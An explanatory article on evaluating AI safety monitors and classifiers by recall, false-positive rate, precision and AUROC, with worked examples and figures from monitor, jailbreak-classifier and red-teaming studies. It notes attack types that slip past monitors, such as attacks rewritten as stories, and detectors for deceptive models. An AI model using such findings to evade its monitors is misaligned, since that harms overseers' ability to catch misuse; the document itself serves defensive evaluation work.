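# Operating-point and ranking metrics for evaluating AI classifiers and monitors

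## Scores, thresholds and error rates

A monitor is a classifier that runs on the inputs, outputs or actions of a deployed AI system and raises an alarm on cases the operator wants to stop or review, such as a request for help with a cyberattack or an agent mailing out stolen passwords. Most monitors give each case a suspicion score, and the operator sets the threshold above which a score raises an alarm. Operating-point metrics count a monitor's errors at one threshold. Ranking metrics summarise how well its scores separate harmful cases from harmless ones across all thresholds; the best known is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). Gao (2026) points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that a monitor can rank cases well and still be unusable at the false-alarm rate its operator can tolerate.

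### From score to alarm

Scores come from several kinds of system. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on detecting cyber-offensive prompts. The main tool is the activation probe, a small model that takes as input the internal states of the language model it monitors. The language model computes those states anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. When the probe's score on a prompt exceeds the threshold, the system can run a mitigation instead of continuing the answer. The team also tested a cascade with two thresholds. It passes prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest for a decision to a second language model, which needs far more compute than the probe.

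Other monitors are language models. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) have them read the record of an agent's work and rate how suspicious it looks on a scale from 1 to 10. The score is the mean of repeated ratings, and the first message whose score reaches the threshold triggers the alarm. The operator can raise or lower the threshold to match the number of false alarms to the human reviewers available.

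An agent's task may contain dozens of scored messages, so the operator also needs an aggregation rule that turns many scores into one decision. Gao therefore describes the deployed object as the combination of a score, an aggregation rule and a threshold. The alarm unit is what a single alarm applies to, which may be a request, a conversation or a whole task. In the example that follows, it is a single request.

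### Ten requests at two thresholds

Suppose a monitor scores ten requests, and careful reading afterwards shows that four were harmful. Those four are the positives, the cases the monitor should flag, and the other six are the negatives.

| Request | Score | Class |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | positive |
| B | 0.90 | negative |
| C | 0.80 | positive |
| D | 0.70 | positive |
| E | 0.60 | negative |
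| F | 0.50 | negative |
| G | 0.40 | positive |
| H | 0.30 | negative |
| I | 0.20 | negative |
| J | 0.10 | negative |

With the threshold at 0.75 the monitor flags A, B and C. Two of these alarms are right (true positives) and one is wrong (a false positive). The monitor misses D and G (false negatives) and correctly leaves five requests alone (true negatives). With the threshold at 0.35 it flags everything from A to G. A confusion matrix sets out the four counts:

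| | Flagged at 0.75 | Not flagged at 0.75 | Flagged at 0.35 | Not flagged at 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positives (4) | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Negatives (6) | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

All the basic measures are ratios of these counts.

| Measure | Definition | Threshold 0.75 | Threshold 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | flagged positives ÷ all positives | 2/4 = 50% | 4/4 = 100% |
| False-positive rate (FPR) | flagged negatives ÷ all negatives | 1/6 = 17% | 3/6 = 50% |
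| Precision | flagged positives ÷ all flagged cases | 2/3 = 67% | 4/7 = 57% |
| Prevalence | positives ÷ all cases | 4/10 = 40% | 4/10 = 40% |

An operating point is the pair of recall and FPR that one threshold produces. The monitor here has one operating point at 50% recall and 17% FPR and another at 100% recall and 50% FPR. Lowering a threshold can only add alarms, so neither recall nor FPR can fall, but precision can rise or fall. Here it rises from 50% at a threshold of 0.85, where the monitor flags only A and B, to 75% at 0.65.

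Accuracy, the share of all cases the monitor gets right, is 70% at both thresholds, although the monitor misses half the harmful requests at one and none at the other. Accuracy is even less informative when positives are rare. Anglin (2026) notes in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* that a classifier can have high accuracy while rarely or never finding the category of interest. If one request in a thousand is harmful, a monitor that never raises an alarm is 99.9% accurate.

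The literature on monitors also uses medicine's names for these quantities. Sensitivity is recall, specificity is one minus the FPR, and positive predictive value is precision. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* (Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a test used to decide which men need a biopsy for prostate cancer. The score is the level of a protein in the man's blood divided by the volume of his prostate. Among 2,162 men, 499 of whom had clinically significant cancer, a cut-off of 0.08 gave a recall of 98% and an FPR of 84%. Raising the cut-off to 0.15 lowered the FPR to 43% and recall to 72%. Lowering it to 0.05 raised recall to 99.6% and the FPR to 97%, so nearly every man would be referred for a biopsy.

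### The two curves

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against FPR for every threshold. For the ten requests, the curve starts at the bottom left corner, where the threshold is so high that the monitor flags nothing. As the threshold drops past one request at a time, each positive moves the curve up by a quarter and each negative moves it right by a sixth. A raises recall to 25%, B moves the curve one step right, and C and D raise recall to 75%. E and F move the curve two more steps right, G raises recall to 100% at an FPR of 50%, and H, I and J move the curve along the top to the right-hand corner.

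AUROC is the area under this curve. It is also the chance that a randomly chosen positive has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative, with a tie counting as half. The table contains 4 × 6 = 24 such pairs, and the positive has the higher score in 19 of them, so AUROC is 19/24, or 0.79. A perfect ranking gives 1, and random scores give 0.5 on average. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so squaring all ten would leave the curve and the area unchanged, though it would change the threshold for each operating point.

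The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall for the same sequence of thresholds. It begins at 100% precision and 25% recall, with only A flagged. Adding B halves precision and leaves recall unchanged. C and D bring both to 75%, E and F lower precision to 50%, and G raises recall to 100% and precision to 57%. The last three negatives lower precision to 40%, which equals the prevalence because the monitor now flags everything.

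AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve. A common way to compute it is to average the precision at each positive as the threshold passes it. Here that is the mean of 100%, 67%, 75% and 57%, or 0.75. Random scores give an AUPRC of about the prevalence, so how far 0.75 is above chance depends on the mix of cases. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) explains that a straight line is correct between two points on an ROC curve, but precision follows a curve between points. Halfway between D (three true positives, one false positive) and G (four and three), the counts are 3.5 and 2, so precision is 64%, not the 66% a straight line would give. The error grows when the points are far apart.

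### What happens when positives become rare

Recall uses only the positives and FPR only the negatives. Adding more cases of one class, with the same spread of scores as before, therefore changes neither. Copy each of the six negatives in the table a hundred times. At the threshold of 0.75 the monitor still catches 2 of 4 positives, and it flags 100 of 600 negatives, which is still 17%. The ROC curve and AUROC stay where they were. But 102 alarms now contain only 2 harmful requests, and precision has dropped from 67% to 2%. The general relation is

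precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + FPR × (1 − prevalence)).

Measures that include precision also depend on the share of positives in the dataset. Saito and Rehmsmeier compare two sets of 20 cases, one with ten positives and the other with five. Recall is 60% and FPR 40% in both. Precision is 60% in the first and 33% in the second, and F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, falls from 0.60 to 0.43. Pramod and colleagues leave F1 out of their benchmark because misuse is rare in the world but common in a dataset made to study it. They report recall at an FPR below 10% instead.

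All this assumes that the mix of cases within each class stays the same when the class proportions change. Fawcett and Flach (2005), in *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis*, defend the assumption for some situations and concede that it can fail in others. When an infection spreads, patients still show the same symptoms in the same proportions, so a test for it should keep the same recall and FPR. In telephone fraud detection, however, legitimate customers include businesses, teenagers and people who keep a phone for emergencies. If one of these groups grows faster than the rest, the FPR can change even though no group has changed its behaviour.

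Medical writers disagree about how often this happens in practice. Monaghan and colleagues treat sensitivity and specificity as stable for all practical purposes, while acknowledging that study design and population can shift them. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, think the conditions for stability are rarely met, because many diseases come in degrees and tests go wrong mostly on people near the borderline. They cite a review of 23 meta-analyses in which about one in three showed a significant association between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity. In their hypothetical example, a test for bacterial infection has 97% sensitivity and 97% specificity in a study that compares infected hospital patients with patients from an orthopaedic clinic, but 72% sensitivity and 92% specificity in the general population.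 At a prevalence of 10%, 78% of positive results would be correct with the first pair of figures, and only 50% with the second.

The second view is safer for monitors, because their test sets often combine obvious attacks with a selected set of harmless requests. Suppose that request B in the table is a question about defending a network, that such questions always score around 0.90, and that the other five negatives are ordinary chat. If defensive questions grow from a sixth of harmless traffic to half of it, the FPR at the 0.75 threshold rises from 17% to 50%, even though the monitor and the prevalence stay the same. Kramár and colleagues report that harmful cyber prompts closely resemble common defensive ones. They measure the FPR separately on four kinds of benign input, including "hard negatives" and long random traffic. An operator can use separate rates like these to recompute the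 overall FPR for a different mix of traffic.

### Comparing methods and judging a monitor for use

Which of these numbers to look at depends on the purpose of the evaluation. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang et al., 2024) distinguishes two settings. In the first, a researcher compares methods outside any particular deployment, typically without knowing how people will use the classifier, where they will set the threshold, or how serious false alarms and misses will be for them. In the second, the classifier is evaluated for a specific application, and the evaluator can estimate these things.

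A researcher in the first position has no reason to care more about one ranking mistake than another, so AUROC is suitable because it weights them all equally. Swapping the scores of B and C in the table would put one more pair in the right order and add 1/24 to AUROC, and so would swapping F and G, much further down the list.

On the ten requests, lowering the threshold from 0.75 to 0.35 catches two more harmful requests and raises two more false alarms, which looks like a good trade. But if one request in a thousand were harmful, and recall and FPR stayed the same at each threshold, the lower threshold would catch 50 more harmful requests among 100,000 and raise 33,300 more false alarms, or 666 for each extra catch. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the cost of a review and the harm from a miss, and neither can be read from the scores. Gao gives two ways to account for them. An operator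 can cap the false-alarm rate and catch as much as possible under the cap, or put explicit values on catches and false alarms and maximise the difference. Kramár and colleagues use a method close to the second, choosing the threshold that minimises a weighted sum of error rates, with the heaviest weight on false alarms over harmless traffic.

Much research on monitors falls between the two settings. Pramod and colleagues compare 17 monitor configurations with no particular operator in mind, so they don't know the exact costs. But they do know that any operator can tolerate stopping or escalating only a small share of benign traffic, which rules out most thresholds. Reporting recall under a cap on the FPR makes sense for such a comparison, although a cap of 10% is generous because it allows up to 10,000 false alarms on 100,000 harmless requests.

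For either purpose, the rates are estimates from a sample, and a recall computed from four positives is very rough. A 95% confidence interval is a range around the estimate, calculated by a method that produces ranges containing the true value in about 95 of every 100 repeated samples. For a measured recall of 0.88, Anglin gives an interval from 0.838 to 0.912 with 300 positives in the test set, and from 0.719 to 0.955 with 30.

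## Choosing which error rate to fix

An operator usually runs a monitor at one threshold. If people review the alarms, each one takes a few minutes of their time. If the system blocks requests automatically, it refuses a legitimate user with each false alarm. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, tested detectors of prompt injection, which is text written to make a language model follow an attacker's instructions. They evaluated both how well the detectors rank prompts and how well each one decides what to allow or block under a limit on false alarms.

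### False alarms when harmful requests are rare

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests a day, 100 of them harmful, and its monitor has a recall of 95%. The monitor catches 95 harmful requests and misses 5. The number of false alarms is the FPR multiplied by the 999,900 harmless requests.

| FPR | False alarms per day | Harmful requests caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 10,000 | 95 | 0.9% |
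| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 95 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 95 | 49% |

If each review takes three minutes, an FPR of 1% requires about 500 hours of review a day, and reviewers check about 106 alarms for each harmful request they find. At an FPR of 0.01%, review takes less than ten hours a day, and about half of the alarms are correct.

The three rows describe three monitors of increasing quality. With a single monitor, the operator can lower the FPR only by raising the threshold, which usually lowers recall too. But lost recall reduces precision less than extra false alarms do. At an FPR of 0.1%, a drop in recall from 95% to 50% lowers precision from 8.7% to 4.8%, whereas raising the FPR to 1% while recall stays at 95% lowers precision to 0.9%.

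### The threshold that minimises cost

An operator who can put a cost on each kind of error can calculate the best threshold. Let p be the prevalence, M the cost of a miss and A the cost of a false alarm. The average cost per request is

cost = p × M × (1 − recall) + (1 − p) × A × FPR.

Lowering the threshold slightly increases both recall and FPR. The increase in recall saves p × M for each unit, and the increase in FPR adds (1 − p) × A for each unit. It pays to keep lowering the threshold as long as the saving is larger than the added cost. The cost is lowest where the two are equal, which is where

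slope of the ROC curve = (increase in recall) / (increase in FPR) = ((1 − p) × A) / (p × M).

An ROC curve is normally steepest at the left, where the FPR is low. Rare positives and more harmful false alarms increase the target slope, which moves the best operating point left. More harmful misses move it right.

For the ten requests in the previous section, prevalence is 40%, so the rule gives a target slope of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, if both errors are equally bad. Going from one flagged request (A) to four (A to D) raises recall by 50 points and the FPR by 17, a slope of 3, so the operator should flag the additional three. Going on to seven (A to G) has a slope of only 0.75, so the operator should stop at four, with one miss and one false alarm. If a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, the target slope falls to 0.5. Flagging all seven is then better, because its three false alarms do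 3 units of harm, while the miss and false alarm from flagging four do 4.

In the service with a million requests, (1 − p)/p is 9,999. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the target slope is about 10. At that point on the curve, raising the FPR by a tenth of a percentage point adds 1,000 false alarms and raises recall by one percentage point, which catches one more harmful request.

A measured ROC curve is a staircase, so in practice the evaluator computes the expected loss at every threshold and picks the threshold where it is lowest. Deciding how large a loss to assign to a miss is harder. Two sensible people could differ by a factor of a hundred on the loss from missing a request about a biological weapon, and the target slope would differ by the same factor. Many evaluators therefore fix one error rate at a level they can defend and measure the other.

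### FPR at fixed recall and recall at fixed FPR

To measure FPR at fixed recall, the evaluator finds the threshold that reaches a stated recall, such as 95%, and reports the FPR there. To measure recall at fixed FPR, the evaluator finds the threshold that produces a stated FPR, such as 0.1%, and reports the recall. Each measure describes one point on the ROC curve, and the two can put monitors in opposite orders. Take two invented monitors:

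| | Recall at 0.1% FPR | FPR at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor X | 60% | 20% |
| Monitor Y | 30% | 5% |

If reviewers can handle about 1,000 false alarms a day, X is better, because it catches 60 of the 100 harmful requests and Y catches 30. But if the alarms go to a second, more accurate classifier, the operator may want the first one to miss at most 5 of the 100 harmful requests. At that setting, Y sends about 50,000 harmless requests a day to the second classifier, and X sends 200,000.

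FPR at fixed recall suits a first-stage filter because no later stage can recover what the filter misses. If the filter catches 95% of attacks and the second classifier catches 95% of those it receives, the pair catches about 90%. A false alarm from the filter only uses some extra computation. That computation is also limited, so it can also make sense to compare filters by their recall when they flag the largest share of traffic the second stage can handle.

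When alarms reach a person or block a user, it makes sense to fix the FPR, because the limit on false alarms is usually the firmest number the operator has. The FPR is also easier to estimate, because the operator has plenty of harmless traffic and can draw a new sample every week, while the attacks in a test set are ones that somebody has already thought of. A threshold that catches 95% of them may catch a much smaller share of next year's attacks.

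*Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) tested out-of-distribution detectors, which flag inputs unlike those in a model's training data, on image classifiers. The normal images came from CIFAR-10, a standard set with ten classes. One of the detectors, ODIN, uses the classifier's confidence to compute its score. With the FPR fixed at 5%, ODIN missed 4.3% of the unfamiliar images from Tiny ImageNet and 50.9% of those from SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs. The FPR was 5% in both tests because it depends only on the normal images. Choosing the threshold with a separate set of unfamiliar images instead reduced the misses to 0.5% and 17.0% but raised the FPR to 19.6%. Fixing the FPR therefore gives an operator a predictable number of alarms, but recall varies with the attack.

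Recall varies just as much for monitors of language models. At a single threshold, the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments missed 2.4% of prompts built from published jailbreaks (tricks for bypassing a model's safeguards) but 42.5% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories.

### Where the two conventions came from

FPR at 95% recall became a standard measure in out-of-distribution detection. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) treats anomalies as positives, so the measure is the share of normal inputs that raise a false alarm when the detector catches 95% of the anomalies. The paper cites three earlier papers that used the measure, the oldest from 2016, and reports it alongside AUROC and AUPRC because performance at one strict threshold clearly separates strong detectors. In one experiment, extra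 training on unrelated images for a classifier of house numbers raised AUROC only from 98.0% to 100.0% (rounded) but reduced FPR at 95% recall from 6.3% to 0.1%.

A year earlier, *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), the ODIN paper, used the same name for a different quantity. It treats normal inputs as positives, so its "FPR at 95% TPR" is the share of anomalies that pass as normal when the detector accepts 95% of normal inputs. For a monitor, that is the miss rate at an FPR of 5%. Suppose a monitor misses 20% of attacks at an FPR of 5% and must flag 40% of harmless traffic to catch 95% of attacks. Its "FPR95" is 20% if harmless traffic is the positive class and 40% if attacks are.

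*Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) notes that studies which cite one another switch between the two definitions without explanation, and Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found papers that give no definition. Both versions remain in use. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) counts normal inputs as positives, while *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting anomalies in reinforcement learning, counts the anomalies. The 95% level does not show which definition is meant, since *In or Out?* (2023) calls it the most common level in the field and applies it to the share of normal inputs accepted. Anyone reading an "FPR95" figure therefore has to check which class the evaluators treated as positive.

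*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) argued for using recall at a low fixed FPR in privacy research, as was already common in computer security. A membership inference attack tries to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Researchers had mostly judged such attacks by average accuracy or AUROC. The paper compares two hypothetical attacks. Attack A is always right about a known 0.1% of users and guesses at random on the rest. Attack B is right 50.05% of the time on every user. Both have an accuracy of 50.05%, but A exposes some people with certainty, while B is useless in practice.

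Carlini and colleagues test a simple attack that guesses a record was in the training data (a "member") if the model's error on it is low. On an image classifier, the attack's accuracy is 60%, in a test where half the records are members and random guessing would give 50%. But of the 1% of records it ranks as most likely to be members, only 48% are, and at an FPR of 0.1% its recall is zero. They recommend reporting recall at a low FPR, such as 0.1% or 0.001%. They prefer recall and FPR to precision because the share of members in the population is often unknown. *LeakBoost* (2026), a paper on a newer attack of this kind, describes the focus on low FPRs as the convention in recent work and treats the full AUROC as supplementary.

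Alignment researchers have since called for the same practice in tests of detectors for deceptive or misaligned models. Several such detectors can have AUROCs around 99% and differ in important ways only at very low FPRs. If a paper doesn't report recall at a 0.1% FPR, a later researcher can't show that a new detector is better at that rate. Researchers who train models against lie detectors argue for fixing the FPR because a provider with a fixed budget for investigating alarms has, in effect, a maximum FPR. They often use 1% as an example and add that a large deployment may need a much lower rate.

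The privacy argument applies only partly to monitors. A privacy attack that identifies one person in a thousand with certainty is a serious breach even if it fails on everyone else, but a monitor that catches one harmful request in a thousand is nearly worthless. Monitors need a low FPR because harmless requests vastly outnumber harmful ones, but they also need high recall.

### What developers fix in deployed systems

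Anthropic has published the most detailed figures, which cover the constitutional classifiers it uses to block attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from its Claude models. The original system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), has one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that this system refused 0.38% of production traffic, and that this rate and the computation it required limited its use.

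For the newer systems, Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds so that a classifier refuses 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. In a two-stage version, they applied this flag-rate rule only to the second classifier, which is the one that can refuse a user. They chose the first classifier's threshold for high recall, so that it flagged the vast majority of attacks from internal red-teaming (deliberate attempts to break the system), and it passed about 10% of traffic to the second. The final version uses a probe as the first stage. During a month of production traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025, the probe sent 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal.

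| System | Share of production traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 red-team queries |
| One classifier that reads output together with input | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two-stage cascade | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Final system with a probe | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The first row is a newer implementation of the original design, with its threshold set at 0.1% on WildChat. It refused 0.073% of traffic, so most of the drop from 0.38% to 0.05% probably came from the threshold or other setup changes rather than the new architecture.

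A refusal rate limits the number of false alarms, though it isn't quite an FPR because some refusals are correct. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, a million requests produce 500 refusals, so there can be at most 500 false alarms. If 100 of the million requests were harmful and the system refused 95 of them, the other 405 refusals would be false alarms and precision would be 19%.

The right-hand column of the table measures successful new attacks rather than recall. Cunningham and colleagues paid people to invent attacks and counted those that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. This avoids relying on a fixed list of old attacks, but one success in 198,000 queries and two in 226,000 are too few to show which of those systems is stronger. They also tested their probes on about 7,000 recorded attack attempts, which allow a measure closer to recall at fixed FPR. Their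 best probe had an attack success rate of about 1.4% at the 0.1% threshold.

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind minimise a weighted sum of error rates instead of fixing one of them. The FPR on ordinary traffic has a weight of 50, the miss rate 5, and the FPR on hard negatives 2. They explain that attacks are very rare and that they want almost never to flag an ordinary prompt, but that an occasional alarm on a harmless security question is acceptable. With one set of ordinary traffic and one set of attacks, weights of 50 and 5 give a target slope of 10 on the ROC curve. If one request in 10,000 were harmful, those weights would treat a miss as about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm.

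Kramár and colleagues originally set the weight on misses to 1, as they report in an appendix, but raised it because the probes missed too many attacks. The old and new weights compare as follows for the probe they selected.

| | Weight of 1 on misses | Weight of 5 on misses |
|---|---|---|
| FPR on ordinary traffic | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Short attacks missed | 16.7% | 8.6% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 69.6% | 42.5% |

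They also tried a metric with hard limits on the FPR but dropped it because its sudden jumps were confusing. Under a hard limit, a tiny difference in FPR can determine whether a monitor passes or fails, whereas a weighted sum changes gradually.

### Can one operating point be trusted?

The usual objection to reporting a single operating point is that the choice is arbitrary and an evaluator can make it after seeing the results. Which of monitors X and Y above looks better depends on which of two reasonable points the evaluator picks. Published levels also vary. In out-of-distribution detection the usual recall is 95%, but some papers use 80%, and Hendrycks and colleagues use 95% for images and 90% for text. In privacy research, Carlini and colleagues found earlier results that corresponded to FPRs between 3% and 40%, which they consider too high for the results to mean much in practice.

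Such a choice can greatly change a ranking. In the Gemini study, when Kramár and colleagues raised the weight on misses from 1 to 5, a classifier made by prompting the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash moved from eighth place to first. Its error rates stayed the same, because a prompted model answers yes or no and has no threshold to adjust. The change didn't favour the team's probes, since it put two prompted language models ahead of all of them, and the paper publishes both sets of results. But an evaluator who preferred one classifier could have published only the results that ranked it higher.

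A single operating point also doesn't show how errors change if the threshold is slightly wrong. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues simulate detectors with the same AUROC but very different score distributions. Some have a wide gap between the scores of normal and unfamiliar inputs, while in others a small shift in the threshold causes many errors. The researchers propose plotting the FPR and the miss rate against the threshold and averaging the areas under the two curves. They call this average the area under the threshold curve (AUTC), and lower values are better.

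AUTC is a poor substitute for an operating point, though. For scores between 0 and 1, the area under the FPR curve equals the average score of the negatives, and the area under the miss-rate curve equals one minus the average score of the positives. In the table of ten requests, these averages are 0.43 and 0.71, so AUTC is (0.43 + 0.29)/2, or 0.36. A few harmless requests with very high scores barely change an average over thousands of requests, but they cause all the false alarms at a strict threshold. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues themselves recommend also reporting the FPR and miss rate at a specific threshold. They say evaluators should choose that threshold without looking at the final test positives, then use it unchanged on every test set.

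Fixing the operating point in advance answers most of the objection that it is arbitrary. An evaluator can base the cap on the FPR on the number of alarms that reviewers can handle, or on the refusal rate that users will accept, and write it down before scoring any monitor. *OOD-RL-Bench* similarly concludes that choosing among its detectors requires deciding whether to prioritize ranking, false alarms or speed of detection. If the evaluator doesn't know who will use the monitor, reporting recall at FPRs of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% covers a wide range of limits on false alarms and would reveal most places where the monitors' ROC curves cross.

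The full ROC curve gives more detail if the axes are suitable. On linear axes, all FPRs below 1% fall in the first hundredth of the width, so the three rates in the million-request example are almost indistinguishable. On a logarithmic axis from 0.001% to 100%, each tenfold step gets a fifth of the width. Carlini and colleagues advise always publishing the curve in this form, even when a paper also reports a single point.

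They also put recall on a logarithmic scale, which suits attacks that identify only a small share of members. This works less well for monitors, because recalls of 90% and 99% nearly coincide on that scale even though the first means ten times as many misses. Plotting the miss rate on a logarithmic scale instead clearly separates the two monitors, at 10% and 1%. The left end of the curve also depends on the size of the test set. With 10,000 harmless cases, the smallest FPR above zero is 0.01%, which corresponds to a single false positive.

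## What AUROC says about performance at one threshold

AUROC is often the only figure an evaluator publishes. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013), in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve an appropriate measure ...?*, estimated that more than 6,000 scientific papers a year used it to judge classifiers. About half of all papers with ROC curves summarised them by the area. A reader who wants to run one of these classifiers at a particular threshold needs to know the error rates there, but AUROC usually only narrows them to a range, which can be very wide.

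### AUROC as an average

For each level of recall, the ROC curve gives the FPR that the monitor has when its threshold is low enough to reach that recall. McDermott and colleagues prove that

AUROC = 1 − (average FPR over all recall levels).

When the threshold equals the score of one positive, the FPR is the share of negatives that score higher than that positive. Averaging this share over all positives gives the chance that a random negative scores higher than a random positive, and AUROC is one minus that chance.

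In the first section's table of ten requests, no negative outscores A, one of the six negatives outscores both C and D, and three outscore G. The four FPRs are therefore 0%, 17%, 17% and 50%, which average 21%. Subtracting 0.21 from 1 gives 0.79, the same AUROC as before.

An AUROC of 0.99 means that the FPR averages 1% over all recall levels. The FPR at 95% recall is one of the values in that average, and it can be well above 1% because the last few positives are usually the hardest to catch.

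*Measuring classifier performance* (Hand, 2009) describes AUROC as the average recall when every FPR from 0% to 100% is equally likely. FPRs below 1% make up a hundredth of that range, so they contribute at most 0.01 to the area, and FPRs below 0.1% contribute at most 0.001. If an operator can tolerate an FPR of at most 0.1%, almost all of the area comes from thresholds that the operator will never use.

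### The range of error rates that one AUROC allows

Let a be the AUROC, r a level of recall, and x the FPR at that recall. The average FPR over all recall levels is 1 − a. Because the FPR never falls as recall rises, x sets a lower and an upper bound on this average.

At every recall level above r, the FPR is at least x. These levels make up 1 − r of the range, so the average FPR over all recall levels is at least x × (1 − r). That average equals 1 − a, so x is at most (1 − a)/(1 − r).

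At recall levels up to r, the FPR is at most x, and above r it is at most 1. The average is therefore at most r × x + (1 − r), which means that x can be no smaller than (r − a)/r. An FPR also has to lie between 0 and 1, so

max(0, (r − a)/r) ≤ FPR at recall r ≤ min(1, (1 − a)/(1 − r)).

A classifier with an AUROC of 0.99 and a recall of 95% can have an FPR anywhere from 0% to 20%. For the service with a million requests a day, that means between zero and 200,000 false alarms a day. The FPR is 0% if 99% of the harmful requests score above every harmless one and the remaining 1% score below them all. It is close to 20% if just under 95% of the harmful requests score above every harmless one and the remaining harmful requests each score below a fifth of the harmless ones.

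The same reasoning gives limits on recall at a fixed FPR, f:

max(0, 1 − (1 − a)/f) ≤ recall at FPR f ≤ min(1, a/(1 − f)).

With an AUROC of 0.99, recall at an FPR just below 1% can be anything from 0% to 100%. Recall is 0% if every positive outscores exactly 99% of the negatives. The top 1% of negatives then score higher than any positive, so an operator would have to lower the threshold until it produced about 10,000 false alarms a day before it caught any positives. A monitor for cyberattacks could come close to this case if a small class of harmless requests, such as those from professional security testers, scored above real attacks.

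AUROC alone guarantees good recall only if one minus the AUROC is much smaller than the FPR the operator can tolerate. Guaranteeing 90% recall requires an AUROC of at least 0.999 at an FPR of 1%, and at least 0.9999 at an FPR of 0.1%.

### What to expect from a typical curve

The limits allow for every possible pattern of scores, including some strange ones. A simple model gives a more typical figure. Beam (2023), in *Resolving power*, uses the most common one, in which the scores of negatives and positives follow two normal distributions. In its simplest version both have a standard deviation of 1, and only the means differ. The distance d between the means is

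d = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The two operating-point measures follow from d:

recall at FPR f = Φ(d + Φ⁻¹(f))

FPR at recall r = Φ(Φ⁻¹(r) − d).

For an AUROC of 0.95, d is 2.33. The threshold that only 1% of negatives exceed is also 2.33 standard deviations above the negatives' mean. It therefore falls on the mean of the positives, and half of the positives exceed it. The following table compares the model with the limits from the previous formulas.

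| AUROC | Recall at 1% FPR, normal model | Possible range | FPR at 95% recall, normal model | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 30% | 0–91% | 43% | 5–100% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 0–96% | 25% | 0–100% |
| 0.99 | 83% | 0–100% | 5% | 0–20% |
| 0.999 | 98% | 90–100% | 0.3% | 0–2% |

At an FPR of 0.1%, the model gives a recall of only 22% when AUROC is 0.95, and 58% when AUROC is 0.99.

Beam illustrates the model by guessing a person's sex from their height. Men average 178.4 cm with a standard deviation of 7.6 cm, and women 164.7 cm with a standard deviation of 7.1 cm, which gives an AUROC of 0.906. Mistaking only 1% of women for men requires a threshold of about 181 cm, and only 36% of men are taller than that. Recognising 95% of men requires a threshold of about 166 cm, and 43% of women are taller than that. Few people would rely on height to tell men from women, even though its AUROC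 is above 0.9.

The table assumes that scores are equally spread out in both classes, and the results change a lot if they aren't. If AUROC stays at 0.95 but positives' scores have twice the standard deviation of negatives' scores, recall at 1% FPR rises from 50% to 75%, because more positives have extremely high scores. More positives also have low scores, so FPR at 95% recall worsens from 25% to 35%. If positives' scores instead have half the standard deviation of negatives' scores, recall at 1% FPR is 16% and FPR at 95% recall is 15%. Positives' scores will tend to be more spread out than negatives' scores in a test set that mixes crude attacks with subtle ones.

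Real scores may not be normally distributed. When Beam fitted a model to predict which diabetes patients would return to hospital within 30 days, both classes had large clusters of low scores that a normal distribution didn't fit. The normal model is most useful as a reference. If a monitor has an AUROC of 0.99 but a recall of only 30% at an FPR of 1%, far below the 83% expected under the normal model, some harmless cases probably have very high scores, and the evaluator should look at them.

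### Two monitors whose curves cross

Two hypothetical monitors have different weaknesses. Monitor A detects half of all attacks perfectly and can't detect the rest, so half of the positives score higher than every negative and the other half have the same score distribution as the negatives. Monitor B detects the general topic of an attack but can't distinguish attacks from harmless requests on the same topic. All of its positives have the same score distribution as the top 20% of negatives.

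| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Recall at 1% FPR | 50.5% | 5% |
| FPR at 95% recall | 90% | 19% |

Monitor A scores half of the attacks above every harmless request. The other half get the same distribution of scores as harmless requests, so they outscore a random harmless request half the time. The AUROC is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. At an FPR of 1%, the monitor flags all of the first half and 1% of the second, for a recall of 50.5%. To reach 95% recall, it has to flag 90% of the second half, and therefore 90% of harmless requests too.

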